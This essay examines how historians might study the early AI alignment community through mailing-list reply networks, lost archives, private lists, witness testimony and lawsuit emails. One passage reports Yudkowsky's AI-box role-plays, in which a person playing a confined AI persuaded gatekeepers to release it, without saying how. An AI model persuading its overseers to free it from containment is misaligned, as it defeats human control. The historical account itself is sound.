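A reply network represents people as points and draws a line between two people when one answered the other. Mailing lists suit this method because their archives record who answered whom in far more messages than a historian could read closely. Historians already use surviving letters in this way to look for people who mattered more than their reputations suggest. For the Extropians list and SL4, a reply network could help show whether the discussion revolved around Yudkowsky and Bostrom or only looks that way to people who search for their names.

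### From messages to lines

The simplest evidence that one message replies to another is a reference in its header. If the header has no reference, a program can search earlier messages for any text the message quotes. Subject lines are a last resort because subscribers changed them mid-conversation. For example, a program that matched whole subject lines would treat the Extropians thread "Eliezer in Design for Dying was: My techno-archaeology weekend" as a new discussion.

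Digests cause a different error. Some subscribers received the list as a digest, an email containing many people's messages. A few of them replied without changing the subject, which is probably why the archive has threads with titles like "extropians-digest V5 #213". The header of such a reply normally points to the digest, so only the quoted text shows whom the writer was answering.

The historian must also decide what counts as a link. Linking everyone who took part in the same discussion is a looser rule than counting replies, and the choice can greatly change how divided a community looks. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) compares two networks from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In the network that linked agents that had taken part in the same sections of the site, 35% of links ran between different communities, compared with 70% in the network that linked only agents that had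 commented on one another's posts. The site's groups therefore look more closed under the looser rule.

Replies also have a direction, which a network can show with an arrow from the person replying to the person answered. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) reports that Gomez and colleagues found only moderate reciprocity in the reply network of Slashdot, a technology news site, meaning that many people answered somebody who never answered them. A plain line between two people would not show who replied to whom.

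It is sensible to test the program on a small sample before trusting it with the whole archive. *The art of connections* (2024) describes such a test on the papers of Sybren Valkema, a Dutch glass artist. An expert built a network of senders and receivers by hand from 950 documents, and the researchers compared it with the network their automatic method produced from the same documents. A historian could do the same with a few hundred Extropians messages, including some from digests and some with badly broken quotations.

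### One person, several names

Unless the historian merges each subscriber's various addresses and nicknames, one busy person will appear on the map as several quiet ones.

Merging different names for the same person can take years on a large collection. Ryan and Ahnert (2021), in *The Measure of the Archive*, studied three collections of early modern letters, including the State Papers of Stuart Britain. The State Papers catalogue had more than 54,000 different names, and their project's team spent two years reducing these to 30,000, using software to help find matches. The catalogue listed William Cecil, second Earl of Salisbury, under that title and an earlier one, Viscount Cranborne. Most of the letters listed under "Cranborne" were letters to him, so anyone who took Cranborne for a separate person would think he seldom wrote back.

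The old Extropians list had only about 2,000 authors, so one patient person could check by hand the cases where it is unclear whether two names or addresses belong to the same author. Signatures, employers' names and remarks about changing address all help to settle these cases. The historian should record each merge and the reason for it, because treating two people as one can do as much harm as treating one person as two.

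### Choosing a period and a weight

A reply network built from a mailing list's whole history connects people who were never on the list together. If A argued with C in 1997 and C argued with D in 2002, the network links A to D through C, but D's ideas could not have reached A through C in 1997. Long membership can also look like importance. Ryan and Ahnert found that James Butler, Duke of Ormond, scored highly as a link between other people. They attributed this partly to his ties to both English and Irish nobles, and partly to a political career that ran from before the Civil War until after the Restoration.

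A common remedy is to draw a separate network for each year, or for a twelve-month window that moves forward a month at a time. Shorter windows show the order of events more clearly but contain fewer messages, so one long quarrel can dominate a network. The historian may also want to include only threads about AI, because the Extropians also argued about air crashes and party conventions, and someone central to those threads may never have written about AI.

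The lines can have weights, usually the number of replies between two people. Ryan and Ahnert chose not to use weights, reasoning that missing letters would distort the rankings less if only whether two people had written to each other mattered. On a mailing list, this would count one exchange of jokes the same as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's months of argument about machine goals. Counting every reply can give too much weight to a brief argument, since two people can send each other sixty messages in a weekend. Counting the threads in which two people answered each other is a reasonable compromise.

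### What the scores measure

Centrality is a family of scores for how prominent or well placed someone is in a network. Historians of correspondence often use these three:

- Degree is the number of people to whom someone has a line. If the lines have arrows, in-degree counts the people who answered someone, and out-degree counts the people whom that person answered.
- Betweenness measures how often someone lies on the shortest route between two other people.
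- Eigenvector centrality depends on the scores of a person's contacts, so a line to one prominent person can be worth more than lines to several newcomers.

For betweenness, a program takes every pair of other people, s and t, and works out what share of the shortest routes between them passes through the person, v:

betweenness of v = Σ (shortest routes from s to t through v) / (all shortest routes from s to t).

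For eigenvector centrality, each person's score, x, is proportional to the sum of their contacts' scores:

xᵥ = (1/λ) Σ xᵤ,

where the sum runs over everyone with a line to v, and λ is a number that is the same for the whole network.

On a mailing list, a high in-degree means that many people replied to someone's posts. A high eigenvector score suggests that the person argued with the regulars. A newcomer who received replies only from other newcomers would have a low eigenvector score.

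Betweenness is harder to interpret. Someone in the middle of a network of letters can pass news on or keep it back, but a mailing list sends every message to every subscriber, so subscribers don't need an intermediary to read each other's posts. Within one list, high betweenness shows only that a person took part in conversations that otherwise had few people in common. The score is more informative for a network covering several lists. Wei Dai, for example, posted to the Extropians list, SL4 and his own list, so he could have carried an idea to people who read only one of them.

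### Two groups and one missing line

Suppose A, B and C have all replied to one another, and so have D, E and F, but the only exchange between the two groups is between C and D. Every route from A or B to D, E or F passes through C. Those routes connect 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of people, so C has a betweenness of 6. D also scores 6, and the other four score 0.

Now suppose that C and D had that exchange by private mail. The network built from the archive then has no line between them, so no route joins the two groups, and both scores fall to 0. The other measures change less. C's degree falls from 3 to 2. C and D had about 1.4 times the eigenvector centrality of the others with the line, and without it everyone within each group scores the same.

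Mistakes about names can have similar effects. If C wrote to D from a second address that nobody merged with the first, C's main address scores 0 and D scores only 2. Suppose instead that the line between C and D is missing, and a program wrongly merges A with F because both sign their messages "Chris". The merged person then joins the two groups and scores 4, the highest on the map.

### How rankings survive random loss

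Ryan and Ahnert tested on much larger networks whether a score that can fall from 6 to 0 because of one missing line is still useful for a damaged archive. They used 174,278 records from the State Papers, 100,277 from Early Modern Letters Online (a collection built up from many scholars' catalogues) and 54,620 from a card catalogue at the Bodleian Library in Oxford.

They deleted random letters from each collection, 1% at a time, until only 1% remained. They also tried deleting people, whole years, bound volumes and whole catalogues, each of which usually holds one person's correspondence. After each deletion they ranked the people again and compared the new order with the original. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

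| Measure | Half the letters deleted | Half the years deleted | Half the catalogues deleted | 90% of letters deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Betweenness | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Local clustering | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

Most rankings changed little even with half the letters removed. Local clustering, the share of a person's contacts who are also in contact with each other, was the least robust measure because it depends on triangles, and losing any one of a triangle's three lines eliminates it. Undoing the team's work on names distorted the results about as much as deleting letters.

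Individual results were just as stable. Three Secretaries of State near the top of the State Papers rankings moved by at most one place when Ryan and Ahnert deleted 80% of the network. Ormond ranked 226th by degree but 38th by betweenness, and that combination still stood out after they deleted half the data.

The main reason is probably repetition. If two people exchanged n letters and each letter survives with chance p, the line between them survives with chance

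1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When half the letters are lost, a pair who exchanged five letters has a 97% chance of remaining linked in the network, while a pair who exchanged one has a 50% chance. Links based on a single letter are therefore the most likely to disappear. Some of these are the only links between groups, which may be why betweenness was distorted more than eigenvector centrality.

However, the comparisons leave out anyone who vanished from the smaller network. They also treat the surviving letters as the full set. Sir Joseph Williamson, one of the three Secretaries, dominates the State Papers because he took unusual trouble to keep and file his working papers. Deleting letters at random can't correct for that, since every smaller network has the same imbalance, so his rank may be too high even though it is stable.

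### When the loss follows a pattern

Which messages are missing from an archive can change who ranks first by number of contacts, as an invented example shows. Carla exchanged messages with 20 people on a list, 15 of whom left before July 1996. Dev joined later and exchanged messages with 10. If each pair exchanged three messages and half of all messages disappear at random, Carla keeps 17 or 18 contacts on average and Dev keeps about 9, so Carla still ranks first. If the archive instead loses only the messages sent before July 1996, and loses all of them, Carla has 5 contacts and Dev has 10.

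Ryan and Ahnert note from earlier research that losing the best-connected people in a social network generally does more damage than losing people at random. For example, Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped AI researchers by linking co-authors. About 17% of the links they counted were between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, roughly 9% of all authors, the share of links between the two fields fell to 9%. Anyone with only the reduced map would think the two fields were nearly twice as isolated from each other as they were.

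Simulation is one way to study losses that nobody can observe. In a lesson for the journal *Programming Historian*, Schmitz, Vogl and colleagues (2025) teach historians to build a simple model of scholars exchanging letters. In a fuller model, CoMSES Net's *Historical Letters*, scholars are more likely to write to people they have already corresponded with, and each letter shifts the recipient's interests slightly towards its topic. The program records every letter, so the researcher knows the complete network. It can then delete letters at random or in a biased way, for example by favouring powerful people or certain regions. The researcher compares the damaged networks with real archives to see which bias produces the closest match.

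A good match would not prove that the bias was real, because different biases might produce similar networks. Schmitz and colleagues also stress that such models are useful for studying structure, not for explaining why one scholar wrote a particular letter to another. A model of the Extropians list might show that archives of its kind tend to exaggerate the importance of famous members, but we could not use it to calculate how many places Yudkowsky should move down in the ranking.

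### Which kind of loss the early lists suffered

For the years it covers, the public Extropians archive probably resembles Ryan and Ahnert's favourable case. It is better in one respect, because it stores both sides of a public argument, while personal archives mostly contain the letters someone received. If the server dropped a few per cent of messages at random, the main rankings for 1997 or 1999 would hardly change.

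The private years, 1991 to July 1996, are the start of the list, and losing them is much worse than losing the same number of years scattered through its history. People who left before the archive opened have no points on the map, and the correlations in the table don't cover people like them. Ryan and Ahnert describe a more fortunate case, John Thurloe, Oliver Cromwell's spymaster and secretary. His own archive was missing from the digital collections, but he still ranked highly because other people's archives held letters from him. A few early Extropians messages survive in the same way on the Cypherpunks list, but far too few to rank anybody.

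SL4's archive begins within weeks of the list's founding, so its email is a fairly sound basis for a network. But the unsaved live chats bias the network against members who preferred to argue there. They will have too few links and appear less involved than they were. The members-only Extropians list that More announced in 1998 may have had a similar effect.

Embarrassment can also give people a motive to ask for particular messages to be removed. In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom wrote that somebody had been searching the Extropians archive for material to embarrass people, and that it would probably have been best if all those words had been "buried and forgotten". Messages that people later regret may well have drawn many replies.

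A historian could measure some of this directly with a web application that Ryan and Ahnert published, which accepts a list of who wrote to whom and repeats their experiments on it. If each entry also included its year, the application could remove whole years at random and show how much the Extropians rankings change. Random removals would still understate the damage from losing the opening years, so it would be worth also deleting the first surviving years to see who rises in the rankings.

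### Why the busiest poster may matter little

The administrators of the Extropians mailing list circulated the addresses of its most frequent posters as early as 1994. A list of frequent posters is easy to make, but it measures how much people wrote, not how much they influenced the discussion.

Reply networks leave out readers who never post, so an author's score doesn't reflect any influence on those readers. If an essay changed the minds of thirty silent subscribers and drew one public reply, its author would gain only the link from the person who replied.

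Founders and administrators shaped the discussion in ways that don't show up in replies. In 1999 More suggested closing the list, which would have affected the debate more than any argument in it, but a program would count his suggestion as one message.

Some of the most influential people also did their main work elsewhere. Bostrom recalled posting only "occasionally", while he was a student in London, and his reputation rests on his papers and his book. Recent attempts to map influence have the same problem. *Finding high signal people*, a LessWrong post, applied PageRank, a form of eigenvector centrality, to AI researchers and commentators on Twitter, starting from six famous accounts. The post acknowledged that the method greatly underrated academics and others who seldom use Twitter, and that it still measured popularity, though among influential people. The starting accounts also matter,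 since a search that begins with famous people will mostly find the people they follow.

People also reply to someone because they think that person is wrong. A reply network of the Extropians' argument about machine morality in December 1998 would put Yudkowsky at the centre, although he later abandoned the position he was defending. He shaped the discussion by giving Bostrom something to argue against, but a high centrality score doesn't show whether someone had this kind of influence or persuaded people.

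Early luck may account for some of the differences between people's scores. The *Random letters documentation* describes a model in which scholars prefer to write to people who have already received many letters. In a simpler version, two equally interesting subscribers start with one reply each, and every later reply goes to one of them with a probability equal to that person's share of the replies so far. In the long run, there is an even chance that one of them will have more than three-quarters of the replies. Real subscribers also respond to what a message says, so the effect on a list should be weaker, but a large lead in replies is still poor evidence of better ideas.

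Reading some of the replies would correct many of these errors. A historian could take fifty replies to each of the leading posters and mark whether each writer was accepting an argument, disputing it or just asking a question. The historian could also count how often people repeated a poster's argument in threads where that poster was absent.

### What researchers have mapped so far

There seems to be no published network study of the Extropians list or SL4. The map in the Extropians explorer arranges messages by topic. In a post, its maker describes the map as a way to browse the archive and doesn't rank anyone's influence.

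The nearest thing to a computational history of the field is *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022). Kirchner and colleagues collected alignment research, used embeddings to group similar texts, and counted how many articles each author had written. They found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were developing in parallel. Their sources do not include messages from either early list, and they did not record who answered whom. Their article counts are useful for finding active researchers but have the same weakness as post counts.

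Roytburg and Miller drew a collaboration network for a later period, using 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords to label each author as belonging to safety, ethics or both. They kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, because the network was otherwise too sparse to analyse. Their main result was that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field.

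Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own field. These percentages fit exactly with the figure above if the calculation leaves out every link to an author who worked in both fields. The two groups of specialists are certainly far apart, but 51% of the authors in the network had published on both subjects.

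In a short summary of the field's background, Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky", as the usual origin story does. They cannot test this with their network, because its earliest papers appeared about two decades after the two men argued on the Extropians list.

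## Private conversations and later recollections

A reply network leaves out every conversation that never reached an archive. In a March 2012 history of the field, Muehlhauser estimated that people had spent hundreds of thousands of hours discussing AI risk on mailing lists, on forums and in person, especially near the Singularity Institute in California and Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He added that people at MIT's AI laboratory had discussed it earlier, but that nobody recorded what they said.

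### What happened off the lists

Some of the missing material is research. Between 2005 and 2007, Yudkowsky and three colleagues worked on problems such as how far a machine can reason about its own reasoning. According to Muehlhauser, they published almost none of this work, partly because they did not want to speed up AI without comparable progress on safety.

Discussion of strategy was also mostly private. In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, a LessWrong discussion from early 2012, a reader asked why the site had so little discussion of which technologies to speed up or slow down. An insider replied that researchers from the two institutes and their friends had spent "thousands upon thousands of hours" on such questions, and that much of this work from the past five years was going into the book Bostrom was writing. The insider was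 answering a criticism and had a reason to exaggerate, but the figure is plausible. Ten people who each spent four hours a week on strategy would reach about 10,000 hours in five years. If the reply is right, some of the ideas that readers credit to *Superintelligence* came from conversations with other people, and nobody can now measure how much those people contributed.

Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments took place in private chats. He played a confined AI, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who had to decide whether to let it out. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the AI got out in March 2002, July 2002 and August 2005. The gatekeeper in July 2002 was David McFadzean, who ran the Extropians' public archive. The players had agreed to reveal only the result, so the public record doesn't show how Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeepers.

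Workshop records usually list who attended. MIRI's *Research Workshops* places Paul Christiano and Wei Dai at the same meeting on approaches to alignment, so they could have exchanged ideas there, but it does not show whether they did. *Summary of the first SoCal FAI Workshop*, a participant's report on a meeting in southern California, is more informative because it describes an idea from the workshop that the writer spent most of the next day writing up before finding that it did not work. The group also set up an email list for people who knew one another personally, so later failures were less likely to become public. Facebook threads can be just as hard to recover, such as the one in which Yudkowsky reportedly asked for a name for the field.

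### The decision theory list

The best-documented private channel is a mailing list on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In 2009 Yudkowsky and other LessWrong members discussed problems in which someone can predict the agent's choice, as a machine's designers or rivals might by reading its code. Muehlhauser wrote that these discussions led to a workshop and then to the list.

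Gary Drescher, who had written a book on related questions, took part, as did Wei Dai, Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev. There seems to be no public record of the members, and memory is unreliable. One LessWrong user said he was not on the list, and another had to remind him that he had accepted an invitation.

Much of the work concerned Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take that box alone, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends taking only the second box. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* summarises UDT as, in effect, doing what you would have committed to before observing anything.

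In April 2010 Drescher sent the list a variant of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent simulates the predictor, learns what the prediction will be, treats it as settled and takes both boxes. But the predictor can work out that such an agent will do this, so it leaves the second box empty. A weaker agent that could not run the simulation might take one box and get the million dollars.

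Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory* shows that the problem became public only in May 2011, when Slepnev posted it on LessWrong with Drescher's permission. Drescher then pointed out that he had distilled it from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Dai and others had already discussed and that had the same difficulty. Someone who looked only for the first public statement would date the problem thirteen months late, and would also miss Dai's part in it if they didn't read the comments.

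In 2011 Dai proposed a revision of his own theory to the list. In this version, "UDT2", an agent regularly interrupts its reasoning to ask which program it would be best to turn into. According to Timelines, Slepnev described the idea publicly in September 2013, in notes from a MIRI workshop, and Dai did so in a comment the following January. Dai's comment quoted his old email, so part of the private message is now public. A commenter replying in the same discussion recalled that Nesov had immediately objected on the list that UDT2 was just a special case of the original theory.

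The most substantial public result to come out of these discussions was a proof that Slepnev (2011) published in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Its agent is a program that can read its own source code and consult an imaginary oracle, which says whether a statement has a proof. The agent follows three steps:

1. If there is a proof that it will not take some action, it takes that action at once.
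2. Otherwise, it looks for a provable payoff for each action.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

The odd first step, known as the chicken rule, keeps the agent from rejecting one box for a worthless reason. In logic, anything follows from a false statement. If an agent proved that it would not take one box, it could therefore also prove that taking one box would earn it nothing, and would then avoid doing so. With the chicken rule, the agent cannot prove that it will not take one box, as long as the logical system proves only true things, because it would respond to such a proof by immediately taking one box. The agent takes one box and gets the million.

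Slepnev credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself. In the comments, Nesov explained that the list had discussed the problem without an oracle and that he had worked out the chicken rule in April. He then combined it with an oracle after Slepnev posted a thought experiment a few days earlier. Slepnev confirmed this account and said he always worried about seeming to grab priority. This is very strong testimony, because the two agreed within days of the event, when either could have claimed more credit. Even so, another comment suggested that Dai and Drescher should be co-authors of any paper.

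Readers of the post also proposed ways to tell sensible "what if" statements from silly ones. One offered two criteria, and another suggested giving the agent a tiny chance of acting at random. Replies pointed out that people on the list had already raised all three ideas. Without those replies, a historian would credit the readers with having the ideas first. The exchange is instead good evidence that people working on the same problem can reach the same idea independently and quickly.

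A reader of the public forums could also misjudge how active the field was. Timelines puts "stagnation?" beside 2012, and even before then a LessWrong member had complained that nothing challenging had come up for a while. Another member thought the private list had drawn attention away from the site. But the list was also quiet, and at one point went about a month without posts, so the decline was probably real. A commenter in the 2012 strategy discussion, evidently Dai, gave one reason for it when he wrote that he had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help dangerous AI as much as safe AI. Someone else suggested continuing the work without discussing the results openly. Later silence on the forums could therefore mean that people had no ideas, or that they had decided not to share them.

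### Four rules for testimony

When documents are private or lost, historians must rely on what people remember. They usually consider how long after the events a witness spoke, what the witness stood to gain, whether other witnesses are independent, and whether the account agrees with dated documents.

The delay between an event and its recollection matters most for details such as dates and exact words. Yudkowsky described his lost paperclip message some twenty years after he would have sent it, so his account needs more support than Nesov's account of the previous few days. Notes made soon after a conversation are better still, particularly if both sides have checked them. GiveWell (2011) published notes of a conversation with the Singularity Institute that February, after two people from the institute had added comments and corrections. The notes mention a plan for a panel of experts to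 make sense of research on confusing subjects such as diet, the kind of project that people telling the institute's story years later have little reason to remember.

An interest in the outcome affects what even an honest witness chooses to report. Muehlhauser was running the institute when he wrote that its decision theory list was home to some of "the most advanced work" on the subject in the world. A reader objected that this was false in many senses, and the text now has "interesting" in place of "advanced". In *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, someone answering on the institute's behalf reports that the philosopher David Chalmers called the decision theory work a major advance. This is second-hand praise in reply to a criticism, so it deserves caution. The same sentence reports that Chalmers was frustrated by how little of the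 work had reached academic philosophers, which is easier to believe because it does not flatter the institute.

Independence can be worth a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that people would tell a certain story 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, and that it starts as an even bet. One witness raises the chance that it is true to 80%. A second, independent witness raises it to 94%:

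(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.94.

If the second witness only heard the story from the first, the chance stays at 80%. Written sources can depend on each other in the same way. Timelines and Yudkowsky's own announcement give the same doubtful date for his Singularitarians list, but Timelines most likely took the date from something he wrote, so their agreement is not further evidence for it.

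A document can also settle only part of a story, as MIRI's drafts do with Bensinger's recollection that Russell suggested the word "alignment".

### Testing Wei Dai's memory

A comment in *Stupid Questions Open Thread Round 4*, a LessWrong thread from about August 2012, can be checked against earlier messages. The commenter recalls that before LessWrong he could not get his decision theory ideas across "to anyone except maybe one or two people", although he had his own very active mailing list. The commenter is evidently Dai, who had run everything-list since 1998.

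On 17 April 2002, in a post titled *decision theory papers*, Dai asked the list he had run for four years, "How many people here share my interest in decision theory" as it applied to the idea that all universes exist. He recommended a paper by the economist Barton Lipman about agents who do not know all the logical consequences of what they know. His question fits his later memory well, since it shows that he still did not know who else was interested.

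The messages also suggest that one of the "one or two people" was Hal Finney. On 17 July 2002, he posted ideas to a mailing list, and Dai later described them as "pretty close" to some of those behind Yudkowsky's 2010 timeless decision theory. Dai's memory seems accurate here too, but a historian should still read the replies to his messages, including those to a March 2006 message that he later called an early form of UDT, because some subscribers may have understood him better than he realised.

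Other people were working on such problems, though Dai's comment could suggest otherwise. Drescher published his book in 2006, and in May 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about a similar proposal by Joshua Von Korff. Dai was describing his own difficulty in finding an audience, which he was well placed to describe. He also had little to gain from the comment, because in it he admitted that he had been wrong to doubt Yudkowsky's plan to make people more rational.

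### How the Future of Humanity Institute began

The founding story of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, has much weaker support. The journalist Tom Ough has told it twice. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, his essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, repeats "FHI lore" that Oxford seated Bostrom next to James Martin, a wealthy IT entrepreneur, at a dinner for major donors. Martin went on to give the university more than £70 million in 2005, its largest gift up to then, and a small part of it paid for the institute.

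The book version, *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), is more careful. Ough again writes that "the details are hazy" and calls the story lore, but says only that the university liked to hold dinners of this kind. He explains in a footnote that Bostrom can no longer recall which dinner happened when. Martin died in 2013, so only a "second-hand anecdote" remains. Bostrom says there was no single turning point.

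| Part of the story | Support | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's gift of 2005 paid for the institute | Both versions, and the university should have records | Very likely |
| The philosopher Julian Savulescu told Bostrom about the money | Both versions | Likely |
| Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraising office | Both versions | Likely, and letters may survive |
| Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner | An anecdote from people who may not have been there | Possible |

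The evidence about the dinner is weak by all four rules. Ough heard about it about two decades later, from people who had worked at the institute and admired its director. One old colleague told him that Martin was "blown away", but Ough does not say whether this person was at the dinner. He also quotes Anders Sandberg on Bostrom's charm in an argument, but Sandberg was not interviewed for a job until July 2005, so he probably did not witness the dinner. Nobody has produced a guest list or a letter of thanks.

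The two versions also differ in smaller ways. Just before describing the gift, the book mentions a documentary that Martin made with Bostrom, so readers may think the film brought them together. The essay dates the film to 2006, after the gift. The essay also implies that Bostrom was at Oxford by 2001, the book places him there by 2003, and Muehlhauser describes him as still at Yale in 2004. The addresses on Bostrom's papers from those years should show which account is right.

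The institute's founding looks less like the start of AI alignment given its early research, which Ough reports was mainly about the ethics of human enhancement. Bostrom later began a book on catastrophic risks, and its chapter on AI grew until it became the whole project. Ough is a better source on the institute's history than on the ideas themselves. He describes the paperclip maximizer as a system told to improve a paperclip factory's output, which is the later popular version, not Bostrom's from 2003.

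### Email released by lawsuits

Lawsuits can make private messages public, providing a record that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. OpenAI responded that March by posting some of his old emails on its website. Musk's lawyers filed many more as exhibits in November 2024, and OpenAI published more in December.

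Each side chose messages that helped its case. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that the founders had promised him a charity, and OpenAI wanted to show that Musk had supported a for-profit company and sought control of it. Neither was trying to document the history of alignment, so the record has large gaps, but its remarks about safety are often incidental, and the lawyers had less reason to select them for what they showed about where ideas came from.

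In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would treat safety as a basic requirement. Altman could have found the worry about AI risk in public sources. Ough notes that Altman had written that *Superintelligence* was "the best thing I've seen" on the subject, and that Musk had publicly praised the book. The emails also show that the two men treated the warning as a reason to build the technology themselves.

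In January 2016, an argument from the alignment community reached OpenAI more directly. Someone whose name OpenAI blacked out wrote to Musk that publishing AI openly could be dangerous, and linked to a post by Scott Alexander, a blogger who had become known on LessWrong. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, discussed a "hard takeoff" in his reply, a term from Yudkowsky's circle for an AI that improves too fast for people to respond. He agreed that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk replied, "Yup". The exchange is strong evidence that the founders knew the argument by then, but weaker evidence that it changed their plans, since a company may have other reasons to keep its work secret.

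In January 2026, before the trial, the court released more evidence, including passages from the private journal of Greg Brockman, another co-founder. OpenAI published longer passages, complaining that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal out of context. A journal written at the time is good evidence of what its author was thinking, but historians would need the complete entries to judge either side's excerpts.

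Participants sometimes release their correspondence voluntarily, which can reveal earlier contacts. In May and June 2011, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell corresponded with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and Singularity Institute donor, about the institute's work. The exchange was on GiveWell's public mailing list by 18 July. Timelines notes that Dario Amodei was on the first call, so he had heard the institute discussed about a decade before he co-founded Anthropic. His presence does not show what he thought of it.

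### Interviews while there is still time

No oral history project devoted to the early alignment community seems to have published its interviews. MIRI's conversations with experts are a partial substitute, though they were mostly about the experts' work rather than who had said what on the old lists. Timelines counts 80 of them by July 2017, 75 of which date from 2013 and 2014. MIRI then gave them a lower priority because each new one seemed to add less. Ough interviewed several people from FHI, but the resulting book includes only selected quotations. Ough also recommends Elise Bohan's doctoral thesis for a fuller history of the transhumanists.

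Some witnesses have already died, including Marvin Minsky and Hal Finney. An interviewer should start with the people whose memories could lead to documents. Max More could say whether he still has the Extropians' early mail, and Drescher, Dai, Nesov and Slepnev may have copies of the decision theory list. Bostrom might remember when he submitted his paperclip paper, or have the email he sent with it.

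Interviews work best when people tell the story in their own words before seeing any messages, because a document can easily replace a memory. The interviewer can then show them the dated record and ask about any differences. For each important claim, it also helps to ask whether the witness saw the event or heard about it, and who else was there. Subscribers who seldom posted are worth interviewing too, since they may be the only source for what they read and whether it changed their minds.

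The full recording and transcript of each interview should go to a library, with the date and any later corrections marked. People who do not want to embarrass living colleagues could ask the library to keep their interviews closed for some years. They could deposit their old email on the same terms, so that later historians could check the interviews against it.

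## Different histories written from the same record

Writers can agree about what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote but disagree about where AI alignment came from, partly because they start the story in different places. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) begins with a human desire for new capacities that is "as ancient as our species itself". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on the problems of predicting technological change, takes the Singularitarian movement as its natural starting point.

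The main histories fall into four groups. Sympathisers, including Muehlhauser in his 2012 timeline, emphasise how early people saw the danger and how many did. Critics trace a lineage, either from eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children, as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres do, or from the transhumanists of the 1980s, as Gleiberman (2023) does in *Effective Altruism*. Historians of political thought, such as Bell and Taillandier (2024), in *Cosmos-Politanism*, place the mailing lists in a longer tradition. Researchers in the field, such as Burden and colleagues, describe a path from speculation to academic discipline.

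| History | Starts with | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser | Samuel Butler, 1863 | Books, papers and fiction |
| Gebru and Torres | Eugenics | Published work, and Extropians messages from 1996 |
| Gleiberman | The Extropians, 1980s | Papers, websites, and a 2002 essay on transhumanist politics |
| Bell and Taillandier | British socialists, 1920s | Published work, UNESCO documents, a futurist's papers and the Extropians archive |
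| Burden and colleagues | Alan Turing, 1950 | Papers and books |

A claim that one movement descends from another can rest on shared members, on shared ideas, or on transmission, meaning that someone in the later movement demonstrably got an idea from the earlier one. Shared members and shared ideas are much easier to find than transmission, but neither implies it. Two movements can have several members in common, for example, without the later one taking any ideas from the earlier.

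*The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) is a good model for tracing how ideas spread, because it checks who cited whom. For example, six of the seven references in a 2011 piece by the writer Brian Tomasik were to people associated with transhumanism or effective altruism, and both people he thanked were also associated with these movements. Shared wording is weaker evidence that one writer influenced another. Tomasik coined "suffering subroutines" that year for parts of a computer program that might suffer. Meghan Winsby used the same phrase in the title of a 2013 paper, and Tomasik could not tell whether this was a coincidence.

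### Early warnings

Sympathetic readers conclude from the record that thoughtful people foresaw the danger of intelligent machines long before it was respectable to worry about it. Some of their interest is simply affection. In the comments on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, one reader wrote that "AI doom" had made them appreciate the history of transhumanism more, and the site's maker had enjoyed checking which old predictions were right.

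A long list of early warnings seems to make the worry more credible only if people reached it separately. According to Burden and colleagues, Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay drew heavily on I. J. Good's account of the intelligence explosion, so Good's and Vinge's entries in Muehlhauser's timeline should not count as two independent warnings.

A fair assessment of the Extropians' foresight includes their failed predictions. Yudkowsky once predicted the Singularity for 2025, according to Globaia's summary of Gebru and Torres's work. The Extropians' old mailing list has about 130,000 messages, and a historian could make almost any forum of that size look prophetic by quoting only the correct guesses.

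### From eugenics to AI

Gebru and Torres set out their thesis in a 2024 paper about what they call the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority). *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence (AGI) to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the AGI movement, and that the movement uses talk of "safety" to evade accountability.

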